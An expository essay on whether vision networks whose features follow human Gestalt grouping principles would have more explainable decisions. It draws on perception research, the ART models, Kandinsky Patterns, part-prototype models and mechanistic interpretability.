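# Human perceptual grouping in vision networks as a way to explain their decisions

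## Grouping, features and explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The patterns they come to rely on often have no name in ordinary language. Perceptual grouping, which psychologists have studied for a century, is the process by which a viewer sees separate elements of an image as one whole. Some researchers propose making the learned patterns follow the principles of human grouping, so that people could explain a network's decisions in terms of parts and objects they also see.

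A network labels a photograph of a leopard lying along a branch, with leaves in front of its flank. It returns "leopard" with a probability of 0.94, and somebody asks why. None of three possible answers is fully satisfactory. A printout of every multiplication that led to the number would be complete but useless to the person asking. An attribution map, which scores each image region to estimate how much it contributed to the decision, might highlight the coat and a stretch of branch without showing what about the coat mattered. A zoologist would say that the animal has a cat's head, a long tail and a spotted coat, but the network may have reached the label in some other way.

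### How people group what they see

In *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms* (1923), the psychologist Max Wertheimer wrote, "I stand at the window and see a house, trees, sky." He said he could in theory count 327 brightnesses and shades of colour, with 120 for the house, 90 for the trees and 117 for the sky. But people see a house, trees and sky rather than 327 separate things, and they don't regroup the shades into sets of 127, 100 and 100. A vision network, however, receives a digital photograph as a list of brightnesses like the one Wertheimer described.

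Wertheimer studied what decides the division, mostly using rows of dots and simple line drawings. The regularities he and his successors found are called Gestalt principles, after the German word for form. Each holds only if all else is equal.

- Proximity: elements that lie close together group. A row of dots with gaps of 3 mm and 12 mm in turn looks like a row of pairs.
- Similarity: elements that look alike group. Space the dots evenly, colour them two black, two white, two black, and the pairs return.
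- Good continuation: elements that carry on a smooth line group. An X looks like two strokes that cross, and hardly ever like two angles touching at their tips.
- Closure: elements that enclose an area group. Draw a line across the left and right openings of the X, and it becomes two triangles touching at their tips.
- Common fate: elements that move together group. A leopard that blends into the foliage stands out as soon as it moves.
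- Connectedness: elements that touch or share a border group. Two discs with a bar between them look like one dumbbell.

Stephen Palmer and Irvin Rock proposed connectedness, a late addition to the grouping principles, in 1994. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient with Balint's syndrome, in which damage to both parietal lobes leaves a person unable to see more than one object at a time. He could not tell a display of circles in a single colour from one in which half were red and half green until lines joined each red circle to a green one. Each joined pair apparently counted as one object, so he could see both colours at once.

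Researchers have not agreed on a complete list of grouping principles, and *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure*, a neuroscience paper, reports that they have suggested as many as a hundred more. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, review recent experiments and report that no single principle proved essential, though certain combinations gave a stronger impression of an object than others. A whole can also have properties that its elements lack, which is why people sometimes tell two figures apart faster than they can tell apart the parts that differ, an effect psychologists call configural superiority.

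Grouping does not settle which side of an edge is the object. Peterson and Kimchi (2013), in *Perceptual Organization in Vision*, define the figure as the region that the border shapes, which the viewer sees as the nearer object. The ground gets no shape from that border and looks like a local background. In Edgar Rubin's drawing, viewers see either a white vase or two dark profiles, depending on which side they assign the same two edges to. The patch of sky between the leopard's hanging leg and the branch also has a definite outline, but nobody sees it as an object.

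Psychologists of the late nineteenth century held that people group whatever past experience has grouped for them. Wertheimer countered with a W placed directly on top of an M. Readers have seen both letters many thousands of times, yet most people see a wavy line between two curved uprights. He did not deny that habit plays some part. Wagemans and colleagues report mixed evidence from later studies of infants. Newborns group by lightness, and infants of three to four months group by proximity and good continuation. But closure seems to have no effect at three months, grouping by similar form appears only at six or seven months, and the grouping of contours keeps improving into the late teens. The dispute has practical importance for networks, because a network that starts from random weights can get its grouping only from its architecture or its training.

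Wertheimer's demonstrations established which factor won, and he saw that one could measure its strength by widening the gaps between dots until similarity took over from proximity. Numbers came much later. In 1961 Tadasu Oyama showed people rectangular lattices of dots and recorded how long they saw rows and how long they saw columns. The results fitted a power law:

time seeing rows / time seeing columns ≈ (spacing within rows / spacing within columns)^(−2.89)

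If the dots in a row are 1.2 times as far apart as the dots in a column, people see rows for about 0.59 times as long as they see columns. Michael Kubovy and his colleagues later flashed lattices of many shapes for 300 milliseconds each and found that grouping depended only on the relative distances between dots, not on the lattice's overall symmetry. When they also varied the contrast of the dots, the effects of proximity and similarity added up on a log-odds scale.

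Human vision may follow such a law because natural scenes do. James Elder and Richard Goldberg had people trace the contours in photographs of natural scenes, element by element, and measured the gaps between neighbouring elements. The gaps also followed a power law, with an exponent of 2.92. This is remarkably close to Oyama's 2.89, but the measurement depended partly on the observers' judgement about what belongs to one contour. An earlier study, which used filter responses from natural images and did not restrict itself to single contours, found an exponent of only 0.6. Elder and Goldberg also estimated that proximity removed roughly 75% of the uncertainty about whether two elements belong together, while good continuation and similarity removed about 10% each. Closure has weaker support, because closed contours were only slightly easier to detect than open ones in an experiment that controlled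 carefully for good continuation. Photographs therefore contain regularities from which a network could learn at least some of the grouping principles.

### From pixels to a category score

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the standard description, in which a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and, if the sum exceeds a threshold, passes a signal to the next layer. The last layer typically has one unit for each label. Training changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data. A feature is a pattern that a single unit, or a direction across many units, responds to.

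In a convolutional network, a unit in the first layer takes its input from a small window of the image, say 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Its 27 weights form a filter. The network applies the same filter at every position and so obtains a map of where the pattern occurs, for instance an edge between dark and light. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, and its units can respond to combinations such as a dark spot with a pale rim. The maps shrink from stage to stage, so a unit in a late layer depends on a large part of the photograph. At the end, many such networks average each map over all positions, which leaves one number f_k for each feature k. The score for category c is a weighted sum:

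s_c = Σ_k w_ck f_k + b_c

A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The averaging discards position, so only the features themselves can still contain information about how the leopard's spots were arranged.

A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix. The result, combined with a code for the patch's position, is a token, the vector that represents that region of the image. The network then passes information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. It computes a match score for each pair of tokens i and j, and a softmax turns the scores for token i into weights a_ij that sum to one. Token i then receives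 the sum Σ_j a_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector computed from token j. A small ordinary network transforms each token separately, and the cycle repeats, often a dozen times or more. By the end, the token over the leopard's shoulder also carries information about the head and perhaps the branch. Each category score is again a weighted sum, taken over the entries of either the average of all the tokens or one extra token used only for this.

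Attention weights determine how information moves between tokens, and each layer computes new ones. Ordinary training doesn't require them to divide the picture into leopard, branch and sky, so they can't be assumed to show which parts of the picture belong together. Architectures that impose such a division do so with explicit additions such as slots or superpixels.

### Why one unit responds to several things

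A single unit in a vision network may respond strongly to both spotted fur and car grilles, which makes the network's labels harder to explain than if each unit stood for one nameable thing. The usual explanation is that the network has more useful patterns to represent than it has units, and that training doesn't reward keeping each pattern in its own unit. Because any one photograph contains only a few of these patterns, the network can represent each one as a direction across many units and let the directions overlap a little.

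For example, two units can represent three patterns if fur produces the activity (1, 0), a grille (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. The first unit responds to all three patterns, so its value alone identifies none of them. A later layer can still detect fur by measuring how far the activity points along the fur arrow and treating negative results as zero. This gives 1 for fur and 0 for a grille or leaves. The results are less accurate when patterns occur together. If fur and leaves appear in one photograph, each measures only 0.5, and if all three patterns appear, the arrows cancel and the layer detects none of them. With hundreds of units and patterns that seldom coincide, such errors can stay small enough for the arrangement to be useful.

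A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers collect activation vectors x from the first network over many images. For each x the autoencoder computes a longer vector f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

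‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. In the toy case, a dictionary with three entries could recover fur, grille and leaves from the two units. With a real network, people then look at the images that most activate an entry and try to name it.

The autoencoder's reconstruction is not perfect, so the dictionary misses part of what the first network computes. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size and the value of λ, and different choices may split "spotted fur" into several entries or merge it with something else. Because the autoencoder separates features rather than objects, even a clean entry for spotted fur doesn't show which spots belong to which animal. Separating objects, such as the leopard and the branch, requires grouping.

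### Three demands on an explanation

Fleisher argues that knowing which pattern each part of a network tracks would not make the network fully intelligible, because the patterns are likely to be complex and to look gerrymandered. An explanation can therefore be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the network's decision, without being understandable to a person. It is a separate question whether the explanation enables a person to predict what the network will do with a new image.

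Suppose the network in the opening example relies only on spotted texture. The zoologist's explanation, which cites the head, tail and coat, is easy to understand and plausible, meaning that it seems reasonable to a person whether or not it is faithful. But it is not faithful, and a person who believes it will expect the network to label a sofa with a leopard-print cover "sofa", when the network will label it "leopard". The complete printout of weights is entirely faithful, but no person can use it. The rule "the network outputs 'leopard' when a large animal lies on a branch" might predict the labels well on wildlife photographs, because leopards often rest in trees, even though the branch played no part in any of the decisions. Success in predicting familiar cases is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and unusual cases such as the sofa are better tests.

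Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be to the network it explains. Many methods explain a network with a second, simpler model. LIME, for example, fits a linear equation to the network's behaviour in a limited range of cases and uses it to identify which inputs mattered most. Critics object that the equation computes something different from the network and sometimes predicts a different label, so it only rationalises the decision. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still give understanding. This is a good reply when the simplification leaves out minor influences, but it does not justify the zoologist's reason, which is wrong about what made the difference.

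### Grouping parts and sorting images

Perceptual grouping also differs from classification, although everyday language uses the verb "group" for both. Brooks, in *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping*, defines perceptual grouping as the process of determining which regions and parts of a scene belong together in larger units such as objects or patterns. This happens within one image, whereas a classifier sorts whole images into categories. Two leopards on a branch form two perceptual groups but belong to one category. Wertheimer's dots form pairs that belong to no category worth naming, and a network can output "leopard" without ever separating the animal from the tree. The word "similarity" is ambiguous in the same way, since the Gestalt principle concerns elements that look alike within a picture, while a classifier depends on what different pictures have in common.

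Under the proposal to build networks that group as people do, a network would first form groups that a person also sees, then compute the category from features of those groups. Even if the first step succeeds, people may not be able to understand the second. The network might outline the leopard exactly as a person would but label it using only the texture inside the outline. It would then again label the leopard-print sofa "leopard", even if it outlined the sofa equally well.

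## The case for features that group as people do

The case for giving a network human-like groups has four premises.

1. People recognise objects through wholes and parts that grouping forms.
2. An ordinary network can reach the same label from patterns that match no such part.
3. A network whose features are such parts can state its reasons in terms of them.
4. A person can then check those reasons.

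The premises come from researchers with different aims, none of whom sets out the whole argument. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) defend the first two in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, but their aim is to make networks generalise and reason better, not to explain their decisions. Stephen Grossberg, who has built neural models of perception at Boston University for decades, holds the first three and says that his models' classifications are explainable. Heimo Müller and Andreas Holzinger of the Medical University of Graz contribute mainly to the fourth, with test images whose correct explanation they fix in advance.

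### Binding features into objects

Greff and his co-authors treat objects as the building blocks of human thought, including language and planning. They define an object as a part of the scene whose own parts can be predicted from one another and which is largely independent of its surroundings. For example, a viewer can guess the hidden half of a balloon from the visible half, but can't tell from the forest around it that a completely hidden balloon is there. They see the Gestalt principles as evidence that people have a general mechanism for finding objects, including ones they have never seen before.

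For premise 2, Greff and colleagues cite experiments in which image classifiers relied on texture more than shape. In other experiments, models that used only small local patterns and ignored their arrangement came close to reproducing the classifiers' behavior. Scrambling a picture while keeping its local patterns therefore impairs the networks' recognition less than people's. Some units seem to respond to whole objects, but Greff and colleagues say each is best understood as "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", a phrase they quote.

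That evidence dates from 2020 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) reports that vision models trained without labels, some on photographs and some on computer-generated images, lacked Gestalt perception except for closure. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained to fill in missing parts of images filled a gap differently when only distant elements changed. They suggest that Gestalt principles may emerge from learning to predict natural scenes, whereas Greff and his co-authors doubted that more data and larger networks would produce object-like units from raw images. Premise 2 is compatible with both views, because it claims only that a network can reach the label without such parts. A network may use the overall layout to fill a gap and still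 classify by texture.

The central argument of *On the Binding Problem* is about pictures that contain more than one object. Suppose a network has four units, for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple produces the activity (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green pear produces (0, 1, 0, 1), so the two together produce (1, 1, 1, 1). A green apple with a red pear produces the same activity, so the activity doesn't show which colour belongs to which fruit. This is usually called the superposition catastrophe. It differs from the overlap that sparse autoencoders try to undo, because here every unit already has a clear meaning.

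An explanation that only lists features would have the same ambiguity. A photograph of a tabby cat on a leopard-print sofa contains a cat's head, a long tail and a spotted surface, so a list of those features would describe that photograph and one of a leopard equally well.

Greff and his co-authors divide the remedy into three tasks: separating the input into objects, keeping the information about each object separate, and relating the objects to one another. The simplest design for the second task gives each object its own slot, and several later architectures develop this idea. All slots use the same format, so the network can apply a relation such as "same shape as" to any two objects, including unfamiliar ones. Greff and his co-authors therefore expect object-like units to support reasoning.

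If a network computes its label from objects and relations, an explanation in those terms could describe the computation itself. However, the authors want each object's representation to remain a learned pattern spread over many numbers, because such patterns help a network to generalise. A slot may then correspond exactly to the leopard while its contents are as hard to interpret as any other activation vector. How a scene should be divided into objects also depends on the task. Someone moving a stack of chairs can treat it as one object, but someone counting the chairs needs each one separately. An explanation in terms of parts would likewise have to use parts of the right size for the question.

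### Grossberg's account of a readable decision

Grossberg's models go further towards premise 3, because they specify both how groups form and how a category follows from them. *Neural Dynamics of Gestalt Principles of Perceptual Organization* (Grossberg and Pinna, 2012) describes the grouping stage. Its example is the Kanizsa square, in which four discs, each with a quarter cut out, make people see a square whose sides cross blank paper. In the model, units called bipole cells complete the missing sides. Each cell has two branches that reach in opposite directions along a line. If there is no edge at the cell's position, it fires only when both branches receive signals from edges that roughly line up.

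Both branches are active between two of the discs, so the model completes the boundary there. Only one branch is active beyond the end of a single line, so the boundary stops. Colour and brightness then spread until they meet a boundary. The completed outlines and surfaces pass to the recognition stage, which could receive a leopard partly hidden by leaves as one continuous shape.

The recognition stage is Adaptive Resonance Theory, or ART, which Grossberg introduced in 1976. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, explains it as a cycle. The input activates a set of features I, which send signals through learned weights to the category units. These inhibit one another, and the one with the strongest input wins. The winner sends back its prototype, the pattern of features it has learned to expect. Features found in both the input and the prototype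 stay active, and the model suppresses the others. If X* is the set that survives, the model accepts the category when

|X*| / |I| ≥ ρ

where the vertical bars stand for the number of active features and ρ, called vigilance, sets how good the match must be.

If an input has ten active features and the prototype of the winning category contains seven of them, the match is 0.7. The model accepts the category if vigilance is set to 0.6, but at 0.8 it shuts the category off and tries others until a prototype matches well enough or an unused unit starts a new category. Once the model accepts a category, the features and the category unit reinforce each other, and the weights change only then. The prototype loses features that the new example lacks, so over many examples it keeps the features they share. Grossberg calls these remaining features critical, and they serve as the model's explanation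 for the label.

Explaining a decision by ART's critical features has an advantage over methods such as LIME, which fit a second model to the network after the fact, because the match that permits the label depends on those features themselves. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, Grossberg (2025) calls the features "causal" and says they control predictive success. He calls deep learning untrustworthy because it is not explainable. But the prototype shows only why a category was acceptable. A full explanation would also have to include the incoming weights and the rival categories, which help determine which category wins.

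The simulation Grossberg uses to illustrate vigilance also tests only part of the claim. He and Gail Carpenter gave an ART model the first 20 letters of the alphabet as patterns of black and white pixels. The model sorted them into four categories with vigilance at 0.5 and nine with vigilance at 0.8. At the lower setting, it put A, B, C and D in one category, a grouping that no reader would use. The letters also went straight into the classifier, whereas Grossberg says the brain would first process them in a boundary stage. The simulation therefore shows that people can inspect what a category has learned by printing its prototype, but not whether completed boundaries would give the category features that people recognise.

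A later version, fuzzy ARTMAP, learns from labelled examples. After a wrong prediction, the model raises vigilance just enough to force a search for a better category, so its categories become only as narrow as its errors require. Its weights translate into rules. Each category has a lowest and highest allowed value for every input feature, and if all the features fall within their ranges, the model predicts a certain outcome. Grossberg suggests predicting how long patients will stay in hospital from their symptoms, treatments and test results. A doctor could read such a rule because every input already has a name. Pixels have no such names, so for photographs the grouping stage would have to supply features that people can name.

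### A label that depends on relations

Checking an explanation requires cases where the right explanation is known. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) builds such cases from simple pictures named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. A Kandinsky Figure is a square image containing geometric objects that differ in shape, colour, size and position. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which some statement is true. That statement is the ground truth an explanation should recover. It may be about the number or position of objects, or about a Gestalt property, such as objects forming a circle.

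The main example uses four objects. A figure fits the pattern if its objects form two pairs, each pair sharing a shape, and the colours match in one pair and differ in the other. For example, two red circles with a blue and a yellow triangle fit the pattern. Changing the yellow triangle to blue would break the pattern because both pairs would then match in colour, but changing it to red would not. The objects can lie anywhere in the square.

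Suppose a network labels every such figure correctly and we make a heatmap to explain its decisions. Müller and Holzinger describe a heatmap as showing which pixels one would have to change to make the image look more or less like the predicted class. For the original figure, it would highlight all four objects, since recolouring any of them can change the label. It would also highlight all four objects in the figure with two red circles and two blue triangles, which does not fit the pattern. Both heatmaps would be accurate, but they would look alike despite the opposite labels, because the label depends on how the objects compare with each other. Rules about position cause the same problem. If red objects must be on the left and blue ones on the right, a figure and its mirror image get different labels, but the heatmap can highlight the same objects in both.

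*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses more abstract patterns derived from these. Each scene has three sub-figures of three objects. A scene is valid if all three sub-figures follow the same rule for shape or for colour: all objects alike, all different, or exactly two alike. For example, a scene may be valid because every sub-figure contains three different colours, which cannot be seen from any single region.

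A verbal rule can also be wrong, even when it is easy to understand. Müller and Holzinger compare their ground truth with two simpler hypotheses. "Two pairs of objects with the same shape" is true of the original figure but also admits the two red circles with two blue triangles. "Two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is true of it as well, but leaves out two red squares with a blue and a yellow circle, which belong to the pattern. Either sentence would probably satisfy someone who saw only the original figure. The test is the set of figures on which a hypothesis h and the ground truth gt disagree:

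(K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h)

Here K_h is the set of figures that satisfy the hypothesis, and the backslash means "except those also in". If the combined set is empty, Müller and Holzinger count the two statements as equivalent. This is a demanding standard for prediction, but meeting it doesn't show that the network computes the label the way the sentence describes. Two rules that agree on every figure with four objects may also disagree when there are five.

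The figures also make grouping easy. Objects never overlap, and the definition requires that a person can tell them apart at once, so the test doesn't cover cases like the leopard behind the leaves. Even with figures this easy, the wording of an explanation may need a separate check. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, learn rules from Kandinsky images without labels for the individual objects. When a rule contains a relation that has no name, they infer its meaning from the objects it applies to and use a language model to put it into words. The language model's description could be fluent but wrong about the relation.

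### A weak claim and a strong claim

The argument can support a weak claim, that grouped features are easier to show to people, or a strong one, that they make the decision itself intelligible. Premise 1 gives some reason to expect the weak claim to hold, since people already see the world in such parts. The strong claim also requires that people can follow how the network gets from groups to a label, and critics reply that grouping only moves the unexplained step elsewhere. Grossberg makes the strong claim for his own models. Greff and his co-authors don't need either claim, because a network could reason better with objects and still be opaque.

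Experiments with people could settle the weak claim. Researchers would take two networks of similar accuracy, one with grouped features and one without, and ask people to describe what each feature responds to and pick out new images that activate it. If the claim is right, people should agree more often about the grouped features and pick the images more accurately. Asking only whether the features look sensible would not be enough, because people may find a feature plausible and still be wrong about what activates it.

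To support the strong claim, researchers would have to change the image and check whether the label changes as the stated reason predicts. In the Kandinsky example, turning the yellow triangle red should not change the label, but turning it blue should. If a network labels an image "leopard" because of the head, tail and coat, then hiding the head should lower the score, replacing the branch with a rock should make little difference, and the network should not label the leopard-print sofa a leopard. People who have read the explanation should also predict these results better than those who have not. Researchers would also need to check that a feature named "head" does not affect the label only through fur texture.

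## The case that grouping only moves the problem

A network that uses perceptual grouping has to sort image regions into groups, summarise each group as a vector and compute a category from the vectors. Critics of the strong claim can object at each step, and can also argue that Gestalt principles don't explain anything. Much of the evidence comes from part-prototype models, which label a picture by comparing its regions with typical parts learned in training. These models don't group regions as people do, but they are also meant to explain decisions in terms of parts.

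### Two classifiers and one cow

Two classifiers divide a photograph of a cow on grass into the same two groups, the animal and the grass. Each classifier assigns a number to each group and adds the two numbers to get its score for "cow".

| | From the animal | From the grass | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Classifier B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Someone who sees only the group maps and the totals can't tell the classifiers apart, although A relies on the animal and B on the grass. If the cow is on a beach instead, and sand adds nothing to either score, A's score falls to 2.0 and B's to 0.4. If the best rival category scores 1.0, A still labels the image "cow" and B does not. For an empty meadow, A scores 0.2 and B 1.8, so B labels the meadow "cow".

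Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that an explanation method should give similar explanations for similar models and distinct explanations for distinct ones, and they suggest comparing models mainly by their outputs. The two cow classifiers agree on the original photograph but not on the beach or the meadow, so they count as distinct, and a method that reported only the group map would fail the test. Schuster and Boge cite a real failure of this kind. Most of the attribution maps that researchers compared looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights.

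Reporting each group's contribution solves this part of the problem. Researchers can check the report by hiding a group, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends for tissue images.

But classifier A's 2.0 could come from the cow's outline or from the texture of its hide. Suppose the outline contributes 0.2 and the hide 1.8. If someone paints the cow a uniform grey, A's score falls from 2.2 to 0.4, and A no longer labels the image "cow". A cowhide rug on the grass scores 2.0 and is labelled "cow". If the outline instead contributes 1.8 and the hide 0.2, the grey cow scores 2.0 and the rug 0.4. Both versions of A produce the same row in the table, and "because of the animal" is a true explanation of both.

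### Why the network finds two regions similar

Many grouping networks compare each region's vector with a vector for each group, then use a softmax to turn the match scores into assignment weights. If a patch of the cow's flank scores 3 against the animal group and 1 against the grass group, the softmax assigns 88% of the patch to the animal group. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but the scores come from comparisons in a space that the network learned. We can say that the flank belongs to the animal because it is similar to the rest of the animal, but that doesn't explain in what respect it is similar.

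Greff and colleagues give the example of two geckos camouflaged on a branch with the same texture. A network that separates them can't be using texture alone, but the outlines it produces don't show what else it used.

Part-prototype models have the same difficulty. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) survey 53 papers on these models, starting with ProtoPNet from 2019. They note that a match between a region and a prototype does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it. In one example they reproduce, a related model gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of bird parts that may look different to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that specially made noise and even JPEG compression artefacts could cause errors in ProtoPNet's comparisons.

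Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared similarity judgements on a larger scale in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). They used 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three object pictures, and simulated 20 million more from the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They then reduced each set to a few dozen dimensions that predicted the choices. Two raters found that the human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as being food, while the network's more often concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed the two. Four other networks had the same bias. Some of the network's dimensions were easy to name, but a direct comparison showed that they only approximated the human ones. This is indirect evidence about grouping, because it concerns similarity between pictures rather than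 between regions of one picture.

The best reply is that researchers can measure what makes two regions similar for a network. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did so for ProtoPNet, which turns the distance d between a region and a prototype into a similarity score

g = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They changed an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and subtracted the new score from the old one. For example, a distance of 0.1 gives a score of 2.40. If blurring the texture raises the distance to 1, the score drops by 1.7, but if changing the hue raises it only to 0.11, the score drops by 0.09. Texture then matters to this match and hue hardly does. In one of their cases, a person might have taken a prototype from a bird called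 the spotted catbird to stand for something green. The test showed that ProtoPNet relied on texture, contrast and shape, and that hue was unimportant.

The same edits could show whether blurring the hide removes the cow's flank from the animal group. But the edits are imprecise. Nauta et al. changed shape by shifting pixels along a wave, which also bends the texture, and the five edits may not be equally strong. Still, they let researchers test the reason for a match.

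### What the vector of a group contains

Suppose a network has grouped the cow's regions correctly and we know why. It then summarises them in one vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers long, and computes the label from that vector. Outlining the cow on a screen shows which part of the image the vector came from, but not which of the cow's properties it preserves. Elhadri and colleagues describe the same gap in part-prototype models, where each prototype is a vector that people see only through rectangular patches of training images with similar vectors. In a model that judged house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods, the patches were so large that they covered several things at once. Viewers couldn't tell which of these drove the decision, and they risked seeing whatever they already expected.

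Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case where finding the right region was not enough to explain a decision. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that highlighting the label does not explain why CLIP relied on it and not on the apple. Better grouping wouldn't explain this either, because a network could outline the apple and the label perfectly without showing why the label determined the answer. The explanation came from units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook therefore want explanations to describe a network's functional organisation, meaning which components it formed in training and how they work together.

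Defenders can answer that researchers may learn what information a vector carries without decoding every number in it. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) distinguish what a model has learned from how it works, using the example of a network that sorts particle-physics data. Adding certain physical quantities to the network's data hardly improved its performance, but statistically removing the same information ruined that performance. The network had evidently learned to extract those quantities by itself, although neither experiment showed how.

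A similar experiment could show whether the cow's vector encodes its outline. If giving the network an explicit measurement of the outline doesn't improve its accuracy, but removing outline information from the images ruins it, the network was already using the outline. A sparse autoencoder might then find where in the vector this information lies. Grouping helps because it reduces the search to one vector for one object.

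### From groups to a category

Knowing what each vector contains still doesn't explain the label if another deep network combines the vectors. The two cow classifiers were easy to compare because they only add their groups' scores. Suppose a third classifier scores 0.2 for the animal alone, 0.2 for the grass alone and 2.2 for both together, so that 1.8 comes from the combination. The Shapley value, a common way of dividing the credit, averages each group's effect over the orders in which one could add the groups. It gives each group 1.1. A classifier that adds 1.1 for each group would get the same explanation, but hiding the grass would lower its score to 1.1 and the third classifier's to 0.2.

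One reply is to make the last step simple too. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity score by a positive weight and adds up the results, which Elhadri and colleagues compare to a scoring sheet. But the model can have many prototypes. The version that Nauta and colleagues studied has 2,000, with 10 for each of 200 bird species. Elhadri and colleagues report that people find a small number easier to interpret, that more prototypes can improve predictions, and that nobody knows how to find the best number.

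A plain sum also can't express some rules that people find easy. In the Kandinsky example with two red circles, the two triangles must differ in colour. If the circles contribute nothing, a blue triangle 1 and a yellow triangle 3, then a mixed pair scores 4, two blue triangles score 2 and two yellow ones score 6. No threshold accepts the 4 and rejects both the 2 and the 6. Other values don't help, because the mixed pair always scores halfway between the other two pairs. The network has to compare the triangles with each other, and an explanation of its decision has to include that comparison.

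Even if the last step remains complicated, groups make it easier to test because it has few enough inputs for researchers to try every combination. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to hide or keep the 196 patches of an image, but only 64 for six groups. For the third classifier, four tests are enough: neither group, the animal alone, the grass alone, and both. These tests work only if the animal's vector doesn't already carry information about the grass from earlier layers.

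### A regularity is not a mechanism

The remaining objection concerns the Gestalt principles themselves. Oyama's power law predicts how long people see dots as rows and how long they see them as columns, but it does not describe what in the viewer produces this result. Philosophers have long debated whether deriving a fact from a law is enough to explain it. Schuster and Boge recall the standard counterexample of a flagpole. We can derive the length of its shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this seems to explain the length. But we can also derive the pole's height from its shadow, and the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, we can use Oyama's law to work out the relative spacing of the dots from what people see, but what they see does not explain the spacing.

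Schuster and Boge quote a passage by David Kaplan and Carl Craver which sets out the mechanistic view that an explanation must describe a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. The principle of proximity describes none of this. Two networks might follow Oyama's law through different circuits, just as the two cow classifiers both arrived at 2.2. A match between a network's grouping and people's would therefore not show how either the network or the people do it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to identify causal mechanisms inside the model, so such a match would not meet its definition.

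The objection is correct, but it need not defeat the proposal. Researchers could use Gestalt principles to help choose the units in which to state an explanation, and look for the mechanism in the network itself. Kästner and Crook think researchers are more likely to find the mechanism in a network than in a brain, because they know every weight in the network and can run any experiment on it.

Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and his colleagues, who traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves, through about 50,000 parameters in five layers. The network combines simple edge filters into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The team used artificial images to rule out that the units respond only to particular curved objects, and found that neither fill nor colour made a difference. They also built a copy of the circuit with weights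 set by hand, and it responded much as the original did. This work shows that researchers can sometimes find the mechanism behind a term that people already use. It doesn't show that they could do the same for whole groups, because detecting a curve is far simpler than separating a cow from a meadow.

### Where an explanation may stop

Each of these objections asks for a further step, and a defender can reply that every explanation stops somewhere, so the question is whether it stops at terms a person can check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts a complete description of a network as a valid explanation, but argues that a good one also needs to be simple, fruitful and hard to vary. Schuster and Boge think the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone repairing a model needs a more faithful account, while someone deciding whether to trust one prediction is usually better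 off with a simpler one. Kästner and Crook say researchers can gain important benefits without explaining a model "all the way down" to its parameters.

People's explanations of what they recognise also rest on processes they can't inspect. The zoologist who cites a leopard's head doesn't know how she recognised it as a head. Zerilli (2022) similarly argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that if a council bans tall buildings, citizens want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded its members, and would learn little from scans of the members' brains. He thinks machines that take over such decisions should by default meet the same standard as people. He also requires that the explanation predict the system's behaviour on new cases well above chance.

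His argument is about justifying decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner on parole, and it is weaker for visual recognition. People have similar visual systems, so a listener who hears "because of its head" can guess which other animals the zoologist would recognise. Nobody can assume that a network's visual system is similar too. Most people who hear "because of the animal" would expect classifier A to recognise a grey cow, and they will be wrong if A uses the hide.

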